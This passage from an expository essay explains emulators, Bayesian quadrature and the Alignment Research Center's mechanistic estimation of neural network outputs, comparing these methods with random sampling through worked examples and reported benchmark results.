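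Measurements may not separate the empirical items from one another either. If a simulator predicts too little fallout, the user may have entered too small a release or the code may be wrong, and running the code more often wouldn't show which. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, report that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method can give unreasonable values for the unknown inputs for this sort of reason, although its predictions of the real process are more robust.

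Statisticians usually distinguish instead between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. O'Hagan's example of epistemic uncertainty is how easily water passes through a particular block of soil. Uncertainty about an output that nobody has computed, called code uncertainty, is also epistemic, but resolving it takes computation rather than physical measurement. In practice, the two are often added together. *Inverse uncertainty quantification of a mechanical model of arterial tissue* (2022) adds code uncertainty to residual variability and model inadequacy to get the total error of a prediction.

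### Predicting the missing runs

An emulator is a fast statistical model of a simulator. The user runs the simulator a few times, fits the emulator to the results, and uses it to predict the simulator's other outputs, with error bars. O'Hagan says an emulator should return the exact output, with no uncertainty, for inputs the user has already run, and a plausible estimate with realistic error bars for other inputs.

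The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives every output a bell-shaped probability distribution and makes the outputs for similar inputs strongly correlated. Volodina and Challenor set out the calculation. It starts with an average output $m$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a rule for correlation, such as

$$r(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{x-x'}{\delta}\right)^{2}\right).$$

The number $\delta$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. A large $\delta$ amounts to assuming that the simulator's output changes smoothly.

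O'Hagan uses $f(x) = x + 3\sin(x/2)$ as a stand-in for a slow simulator. Suppose the user has run it at 1 and 3, with outputs of 2.44 and 5.99, and wants to predict the output at 2. She starts with $m = 4$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\delta = 2$. The output at 2 then has a correlation of 0.78 with each of the other two outputs, which have a correlation of 0.37 with each other.

Let $F$ be the list of outputs so far, $K$ the table of correlations between the runs, and $r$ the list of correlations between the new input and each run. The rules of conditional probability give the new estimate and its variance:

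$$m + r^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}(F - m), \qquad \sigma^2\bigl(1 - r^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}r\bigr).$$

Here $r^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}$ gives each run a weight of about 0.57, so the estimate is

$$4 + 0.57\,(2.44 - 4) + 0.57\,(5.99 - 4) \approx 4.25,$$

with a standard deviation of 0.67. The true output is 4.52, well within the error bars. If the user runs the code at 2, the standard deviation there drops to zero.

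Once she has chosen $\sigma$ and $\delta$, the error bars depend only on where she has run the simulator, because the variance formula doesn't contain the outputs. With $\delta = 1$, which assumes a rougher function, the same two runs would give an estimate of 4.16 with a standard deviation of 1.71. In practice, users estimate $\sigma$ and $\delta$ from the runs, then check whether the outputs of some extra runs fall inside the error bars as often as they should. If $\delta$ is too large, too many will fall outside.

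Volodina and Challenor tried an emulator on $e^{0.5x} + 4\cos x$, using six runs at evenly spaced inputs between −4 and 3. The true curve stayed within two standard deviations of the emulator's estimate except near the ends of the range.

According to O'Hagan, an emulator built from a few hundred runs can often replace hundreds of thousands of random runs. One reason is that most simulators respond strongly to only a few of their inputs. Two hundred runs are very sparse in a space of 25 inputs, but if only five inputs matter, the same runs can cover those five quite well.

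An emulator also lets the user separate code uncertainty from uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose the right input is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Before running the simulation at 2, the user estimates the average of the three outputs at about 4.23, with a standard deviation of 0.22 that comes entirely from the missing run. After the run, the user knows the average is 4.32. But the output for the real situation could still be 2.44, 4.52 or 5.99, and someone has to measure the input to find out which.

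All of this is standard probability theory, which shouldn't allow any uncertainty about $f(2)$. It works here because the emulator doesn't use the code. Volodina and Challenor treat the simulator as a black box, known only through its inputs and outputs. Good's suggestion of treating a digit of π as an entry in a random table works the same way. Mining engineers use similar formulas, under the name kriging, to estimate how much ore lies between boreholes. Their uncertainty is statistical, since nobody has seen that rock, but the formulas can treat it the same way as uncertainty about code that nobody has run.

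### An integral as an unknown number

Probabilistic numerics applies the same approach to the calculations inside a program. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) argue in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* that it makes sense to assign probabilities to the solution of an equation even when every number in the equation is known, because probability can describe missing information where nothing is random. For example, a computer can evaluate a function at only finitely many points, but the function's exact integral depends on its values across the whole range of integration.

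Hennig and colleagues credit the statistician Persi Diaconis with making perhaps the first clear link between this view and a standard method of integration, in 1988. Diaconis traced the idea to Henri Poincaré in the nineteenth century. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) also names earlier work by F. M. Larkin and by Joseph Kadane, one of Seidenfeld's co-authors. It adds that statisticians account for many sources of uncertainty but routinely neglect the numerical error in their computations.

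Suppose someone wants the area under a curve,

$$I = \int_0^1 f(x)\,dx,$$

and can calculate $f(x)$ for any $x$ but has no formula for the area. A simple prior for $f$ is Brownian motion, the path of a particle that random collisions push up and down. The path starts at $f(0) = 0$. Over an interval of width $h$, its height changes by an amount with mean 0 and variance $h$, independently of what it does elsewhere. Before any evaluations, this prior gives the area a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58.

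Now suppose she evaluates $f$ at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Her best estimate of the curve between two neighbouring points is the straight line that joins them. The area under each line is a trapezoid, so adding the ten areas gives the trapezoid rule, which students learn without any mention of probability.

The prior also says how far the curve may stray from the line. If $s$ and $t$ are the distances of two places from the left end of an interval, with $s \le t$, the deviations there have covariance $s(h-t)/h$. The variance of the area between the curve and the line is therefore

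$$2\int_0^h\!\int_0^t \frac{s(h-t)}{h}\,ds\,dt = \frac{h^3}{12}.$$

The ten intervals are independent, so their variances add up:

$$10 \times \frac{0.1^3}{12} = \frac{1}{1200}, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1200}} \approx 0.029.$$

*Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives the general result for intervals of any width. For $N$ equal intervals, the standard deviation is $1/(N\sqrt{12})$, so doubling $N$ halves it.

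### Error bars that are too wide or too narrow

The function $x^2$ is a good test because calculus gives the exact area, 1/3. The last column of the table uses a prior with an adjustable scale, $\sigma$. The variance over an interval is $\sigma^2 h$, and the user estimates $\sigma$ from the values she has calculated.

| Intervals | Trapezoid estimate | Actual error | Standard deviation, fixed prior | Standard deviation, fitted scale |
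|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.0017 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.33375 | 0.00042 | 0.014 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | 0.33335 | 0.000017 | 0.0029 | 0.00033 |

With 100 intervals, the error bar from the fixed prior is more than 170 times the actual error. Fitting the scale narrows the bar, but it is still 20 times too wide. The prior is over Brownian paths, which are jagged everywhere, so it allows for wiggles that the smooth function $x^2$ doesn't have. Hennig and colleagues found the same mismatch with a more complicated smooth function. With a smooth prior, the estimate converged faster and the error bars shrank about as quickly as the real error. When they repeated the test on a function drawn from the rough prior, the trapezoid rule's error bars were right and those from the smooth prior were much too narrow.

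Error bars that are too narrow do more harm. The function $\sin^2(10\pi x)$ equals 0 at all eleven grid points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, so the trapezoid rule estimates the area as 0. The true area is 1/2, which is more than 17 standard deviations away under the fixed prior. Fitting the scale makes this worse, because eleven zeros give a fitted standard deviation of 0, which means complete certainty in a wrong answer.

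One more evaluation, at 0.05, gives 1. The estimate rises to 0.05 and the fitted standard deviation to about 0.053. Mahsereci and Karvonen explain that new data never increase the variance under a fixed prior, but can increase it when the user re-estimates the prior, for instance because the function turns out to be much rougher than it looked.

Some priors give complete certainty whatever the real function is. If the prior allows only polynomials with at most $N$ coefficients, $N$ evaluations determine the polynomial and the standard deviation is zero. Mahsereci and Karvonen show that many classical integration rules correspond to priors like this. One of Garrabrant and colleagues' requirements for good reasoning about mathematics is that nobody should hold extreme beliefs without a proof. These priors violate that requirement for any function that isn't such a polynomial.

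### What the prior describes

Nobody drew $\sin^2(10\pi x)$ at random from a collection of Brownian paths, so it isn't obvious what the prior's probabilities refer to. They could describe frequencies across many problems. Hennig and colleagues mention a theorem of Paul Erdős and Mark Kac that the number of different prime factors of whole numbers follows a bell curve, although nothing about any particular number is random. Error bars could be right in that sense if they covered the true answer for 95% of the integrals a program computes. But someone has to decide which integrals count as similar, and a user usually cares about only one.

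Hennig and colleagues reply that the computer, unlike the mining engineer, has a complete description of the function in its source code, so it can often check whether an assumption holds, such as how many times the function is differentiable. This works well for $\sin^2(10\pi x)$, because the formula shows that the function repeats every 0.1 and that a grid with the same spacing is a terrible choice. The error bar was wrong because the method didn't use information that the user already had.

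If a simulator has thousands of lines of code, deriving the right prior from the code may be as hard as predicting the output. Mahsereci and Karvonen consider some mismatch between the prior and the function "inevitable in anything more complicated than toy examples".

It is also possible to read the error bar without any probabilities. Mahsereci and Karvonen describe a theorem by which the same standard deviation limits the worst error over a whole class of functions. For the Brownian prior, the limit is

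$$|\text{error}| \le \sqrt{\int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx} \;\times\; \text{standard deviation},$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the function. With ten intervals, this allows an error of up to 0.033 for $x^2$ and 0.64 for $\sin^2(10\pi x)$, and both actual errors are within the limits. The guarantee applies to a single fixed function, which is what the user has. But she needs to know how steep the function is, and the values at her grid points can't tell her that. It also can't justify the original probabilities, because Brownian paths are too jagged to have a slope and so fall outside the class.

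Random sampling avoids most of these difficulties. If the user picks ten points at random and averages the values of $\sin^2(10\pi x)$, the result will typically be within about 0.11 of the true value, 1/2. As in the random test for primes, ordinary statistics apply because she chooses the points at random. Progress is slow, since halving the error takes four times as many points. Hennig and colleagues object that random sampling fails to use what people know about a function, such as that it is smooth. Mahsereci and Karvonen, who favour the Bayesian method, concede that it can never be as general as random sampling.

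There is better evidence that the method saves computing than that its error bars are right. Hennig and colleagues tested a version on a 19-dimensional integral from astronomy, which measures how well a two-planet model explains a star's motion. This version assumed a smooth function that is never negative, chose its own evaluation points, and became accurate much faster than the random methods. But the result concerns accuracy on one problem, and Mahsereci and Karvonen complain that tests on realistic problems make it hard to tell why one method beats another.

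*Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) proves that the error bars of one version of Bayesian quadrature are reliable under certain conditions. Every evaluation must contain some random noise, the method's bias must be negligible next to the effect of that noise, and the reported standard deviation must match that effect. The guarantee therefore relies on noise that varies when the user repeats the calculation. Exact evaluations of $x^2$ on a fixed grid give the same error every time, so a 95% interval either always contains the true integral, 1/3, or never does.

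Theorists have also tried to clarify the foundations. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017) said the field had lacked clear statistical principles, and they set out when a numerical method counts as Bayesian. They extended this to chains of calculations in which each step passes its uncertainty to the next. Hennig and colleagues hope that such chains will show which step causes most of the error, so that a program doesn't spend hours refining a number that depends on a rough guess. This requires the error bars to be about right at every step.

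### One number at a time

Fixed priors give a partial answer to Savage's question about the effort of thinking, because the user can calculate the width of the error bar before doing any evaluations. Going from 10 intervals to 20 will reduce it from 0.029 to 0.014, and reducing it to 0.001 will take 289 intervals. If she trusts the prior, she can weigh the extra accuracy against the extra computation it requires. Hennig and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to decide where to evaluate a function next.

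Logical induction can't be directed in this way, but it assigns probabilities to every sentence of a formal language. An emulator or an integration rule applies to only one function, and a person has to supply the prior. These methods also don't represent uncertainty about their own arithmetic. A program generally has to solve $N$ linear equations to produce an error bar from $N$ evaluations, and it has no probabilities for the solution before finding it.

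## A neural network whose weights are known

A neural network is another function whose complete definition someone can have without knowing its average output. It multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple rule to each result, and repeats this layer after layer. A common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the output for any input.

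Suppose the inputs are 256 numbers, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The weights and the formula for the bell curve then determine the network's average output over all such inputs. This average is an integral, like the areas in the previous section, but over 256 dimensions instead of one. A grid with only ten values for each input would have $10^{256}$ points.

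### Sampling in place of computing

The standard way around this is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs. If the output has variance $V$ across inputs, the average of $N$ runs has an expected squared error of $V/N$ in any number of dimensions.

Someone who knows a network's weights isn't missing any facts about the network, so her uncertainty about its average output is logical. Estimating that average looks just like conducting an opinion poll, but a pollster is missing facts. She doesn't know the opinions of the people she hasn't asked, and she can't work them out by reasoning alone. The person with the weights may also be unsure which input the network will receive next. That uncertainty is empirical, but it has no bearing on the average.

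A computer usually generates the "random" inputs with a pseudorandom program. Someone who has that program and its seed is in the same position as Clara was with the simulated dice.

Sampling uses the weights only to run the network, so it would work equally well if we could see only the network's outputs. Sometimes we can instead use calculus to find the average output directly from the weights. For example, if a single neuron applies ReLU to one standard normal input, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from a hundred random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

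Sampling is weakest for rare events. If a network does something for one input in a billion, a sample of a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives this as a reason to look for another method. The centre, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if it would happen too rarely to show up in tests.

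### Unrelated until a reason appears

The centre's alternative is to reason from the weights, making a default assumption wherever an exact calculation would take too long. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the assumption. If someone has estimates for two quantities $X$ and $Y$ but knows nothing about how they are related, she should provisionally use

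$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. She should revise the estimate if she later notices a connection. Christiano and his co-authors don't present the idea as new, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form in 2012.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were unrelated, both would hold with probability about $1/(\ln x)^2$. Adding this up for every $x$ up to a million gives a prediction of about 6,250 pairs. But if $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on partly offset this, and all these corrections together raise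 the prediction by about 32%, to roughly 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

Nothing about the primes is random, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. The estimate rests on a reason to expect about that many, unless the primes have further structure that people have overlooked. Counting twin primes and extrapolating would give a similar figure but wouldn't explain it.

The overlooked structure may be decisive. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the same first step again predicts about 6,250 below a million. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler case, the equation $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that it has a solution, with only about three expected among numbers up to a million. In fact it has none, because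 a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones.

These probabilities therefore allow for chance, but not for the possibility that someone will find a connection. A probability of 1 can later become 0. Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, which is closer to the first guess than to the second.

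#### How this relates to logical uncertainty

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into a definite procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator. A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator would always return a best guess based on whatever arguments it has received so far. They listed six properties it should have, such as giving the same answer if someone repeats an argument, but knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

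Christiano and colleagues treat earlier theories of logical uncertainty, including Gaifman's and logical induction, as related work with a different aim. Those theories mainly concern consistency and learning from past cases. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out the argument above. It might come to give such arguments weight after many of them have succeeded, just as its traders learn the frequency of sevens. Christiano and colleagues think people are in the same position, since they have noticed that this kind of reasoning works and are now trying to say what it is.

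Logical induction's guarantees apply only in the long run. A heuristic argument gives a figure for a particular claim now, and a reason for that figure, but no guarantee.

### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center proposes a standard for judging such methods. Its matching sampling principle says, roughly, that for any network there is a short explanation of the network's structure from which an estimator can do at least as well as sampling. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$. In about the time it takes to run the network $N$ times, the estimate $G$ should satisfy

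$$\bigl(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\bigr)^2 \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}[M(x)]}{N}.$$

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it must deduce the average from the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and it doesn't have to be understandable to humans.

As it stands, the condition is too easy to meet, because the explanation could just state the average. The centre's final version requires the estimator to answer a family of related questions about the network, because a short explanation can't contain all the answers. It then compares the estimator's average squared error over the family with that of sampling.

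#### Three conditions at once

The benefit of knowing the structure is clearest for a rare event. Suppose that an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that someone has worked out from the structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to produce the catastrophe once, whereas sampling the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in all.

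The second figure gives only a rough estimate, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. With 100 million runs for each condition, the product would typically be within about 17% of the true value, and the total of 300 million runs would still be far below $10^{18}$.

This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If the other two always held whenever the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and counting each condition separately would not reveal the error.

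#### Why structure might be enough

Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary digits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis that treats its parts as independent gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. To match this, a mechanistic method has to account for the source of the 0.01 difference.

The Alignment Research Center describes two possible sources. Different parts of the circuit may be correlated because they share inputs, and an explanation can include this fact. Or the output may depend on only the first ten digits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. No deeper reason exists in that case, but an explanation can still include the fact that only ten digits matter, which lets the estimator check all 1,024 combinations.

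If there is time to check only 512 of them, the estimator has to default to 50% for the rest. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. This is why the principle is limited to matching sampling in general. If a network's behaviour has no pattern left to find, knowing its structure can't save much work. The centre expects to save far more work on trained networks, which should have a lot of structure.

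One of the centre's examples shows how strictly it separates deduction from sampling. Suppose an analysis of a network with 20 binary inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tries. A mechanistic estimator should then answer $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural reason to think the other inputs are similar. Sampling would give 1. If the hundred inputs were chosen at random, sampling is clearly the better guide, because a hundred outputs of 1 would be very unlikely unless at least about 97% of all inputs gave 1. The centre replies that if a network always outputs 1, there must be a short explanation for this, and that the estimator should receive it. But until someone finds that explanation, a person who needs an answer should use the sample.

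### Passing a bell curve through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the kind of network described above, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Its width, $n$, is the number of neurons in each layer. The weights are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard way to set up a network before training. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output, not the average across random networks.

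The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the neurons' values at each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It describes these distributions by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and the covariances between pairs. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided each neuron's distribution is, along with relations among three neurons that the covariances don't capture. All cumulants from the third order up are zero for a normal distribution.

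A very small network shows how this works. The input $x$ comes from the standard bell curve, and the first layer has two neurons,

$$a = \max(x, 0), \qquad b = \max(-x, 0).$$

The first-layer outputs $a$ and $b$ each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The second layer has one neuron, $\max(a-b, 0)$. We can estimate its average by treating $a-b$ as following a bell curve with mean 0, in which case the average after ReLU is 0.399 times the standard deviation of $a-b$.

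Whenever one of $a$ and $b$ is positive, the other is 0, so their covariance is −0.159. With this covariance included, the variance of $a-b$ is 1 and the estimate is 0.399, which is exactly right because $a-b$ equals $x$. If $a$ and $b$ were independent, the variance would be only $0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682$, and the estimate would be 0.329.

In a large network the description is only approximate. ReLU outputs don't follow a bell curve, but each neuron in the next layer adds up many of them with random weights, and such sums usually come close to a bell curve. The method therefore needs wide layers. Covariances between different neurons are also small in a wide network, so Wu and his co-authors can approximate them with the first term of a series. The neurons in the two-neuron example are too strongly related for this approximation, which gives a covariance of −0.25 and an estimate of 0.434.

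The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some maximum order $K$. With 256 neurons there are 32,896 second-order cumulants and more than 2.8 million third-order ones, so each increase in $K$ requires much more computation. But a larger $K$ also makes the squared error shrink faster as the network's width $n$ grows, in proportion to $1/n^K$. Storing the higher-order cumulants in compressed form reduces the computing time by a factor of about $n$.

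Ignoring small relations works only if someone has first worked out which ones are small. A neuron's own variance, for example, doesn't shrink with width as the covariances do, so the algorithm has to calculate such terms more precisely. When Wu and colleagues left out this refinement and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

### Error for a given amount of computing

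The baseline was Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method reaches a given squared error $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Their method is therefore about $n$ times faster once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation rules, which exclude ReLU, and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most on the order of $1/n^2$.

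The experiments used ReLU. To find the right answers, Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network, so sampling was still the judge of the method that avoids it. For networks of width 256, the results depended heavily on the number of hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output:

| Hidden layers | The best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
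| 1 | Exact |
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

A more evenly spread kind of sampling, called quasi-Monte Carlo, was at most about 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

The advantage was larger for rare events. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 random runs, and its typical error for probabilities near 1 in 570,000 was less than 30% of the true value.

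An event that rare would occur in only about one of every hundred samples of 5,695 runs. The other 99 samples would give an estimate of 0, and the one containing the event would give an estimate about a hundred times too high. The typical error of sampling is then ten times the true probability, which is worse than always guessing 0. The new method outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities of about 1 in 50 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing 0.

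Wu and colleagues also used sampling to estimate the first three orders of cumulants just before the final step, then calculated the rare event's probability from those estimates. This method came second, which suggests that part of the gain comes from using the shape of the distribution instead of waiting for the event to occur, and part from calculating that shape from the weights.

The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with $L$ hidden layers the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. With $K=3$, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The method also does badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make its estimates worse. The comparisons with sampling count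 arithmetic operations. In running time, the method still beat sampling for two hidden layers, but it generally compared less well with sampling than it did by operation count, because the program was inefficient.

### A contest with deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on these results. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but the centre strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

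The warm-up round used 8 hidden layers, and Phase 1 used 32, with a width of 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers' update for contestants, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16, partly to make cumulant-based methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had done well. The budget in each phase was enough to run a network on roughly 65,000 inputs.

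One Phase 1 entry is hard to classify as either sampling or calculation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes running every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs. The method uses no randomness, but it doesn't analyse the weights either, so it is closer to the trapezoid rule than to Wu and colleagues' algorithm. On the public test networks, its score, which combines error and the amount of computation used, was 4.2 times better than that of the Monte Carlo reference.

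The matching sampling principle is that a good mechanistic method exists. Phase 1 doesn't refute it, because such a method could exist even if contestants didn't find it within six weeks. But Phase 1 does show that sampling was still the better choice in practice for deep random networks, the simplest kind after wide and shallow ones.

### From random weights to trained ones

None of these results covers trained networks, which are the ones people use. Training adjusts the weights to suit a task, so they are no longer independent random numbers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order relations among neurons can then become much more important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order relations would miss them.

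Wu and colleagues tried their estimates in training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the method's estimate of the average difference between the two instead of an estimate from samples. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with about the same amount of computing. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

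The centre compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each step of training is the inductive step. As *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan, a program would monitor training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and pass it to the estimator as advice about which relations to track. The centre has partial results for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

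#### Should structure always be enough?

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that produced the weights. They argue mainly that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing what to check. If a network's average differs from a simple estimate by more than chance would explain, the difference must have a cause that an explanation can describe. The conjecture has also held up for several other random problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logical formula.

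They admit that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy, without having them play. The difference in their results has a cause, but a description of it may not be short, and it may not be possible to find one in a reasonable time. The cubic equation shows that a missed connection can completely spoil an estimate. Random sampling avoids this problem because its error formula holds whether or not anyone understands the network.

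Weights selected for unusual behaviour pose a further difficulty. Suppose a training program tries a huge number of random settings and keeps the one whose average output happens to be highest. That average is then unusual for no structural reason. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the explanation would have to include the claim that the setting is unusually lucky, and that the estimator would have to take this claim as given, with no way to check it. This seems reasonable if the explanation comes from a program that monitored the selection. But the estimator is then relying on a report of someone else's computation, as a person does when looking up a digit of π, rather than on the network's structure.

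A stronger version of the principle has failed. The squared error of sampling after $n$ runs is about $V/n$, so the sum of these errors over $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ grows without limit. The centre had conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, enough to keep the sum finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report methods that achieve this for random logical formulas and two other problems. They also report a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The original principle, under which a mechanistic method need only match sampling, is still open.
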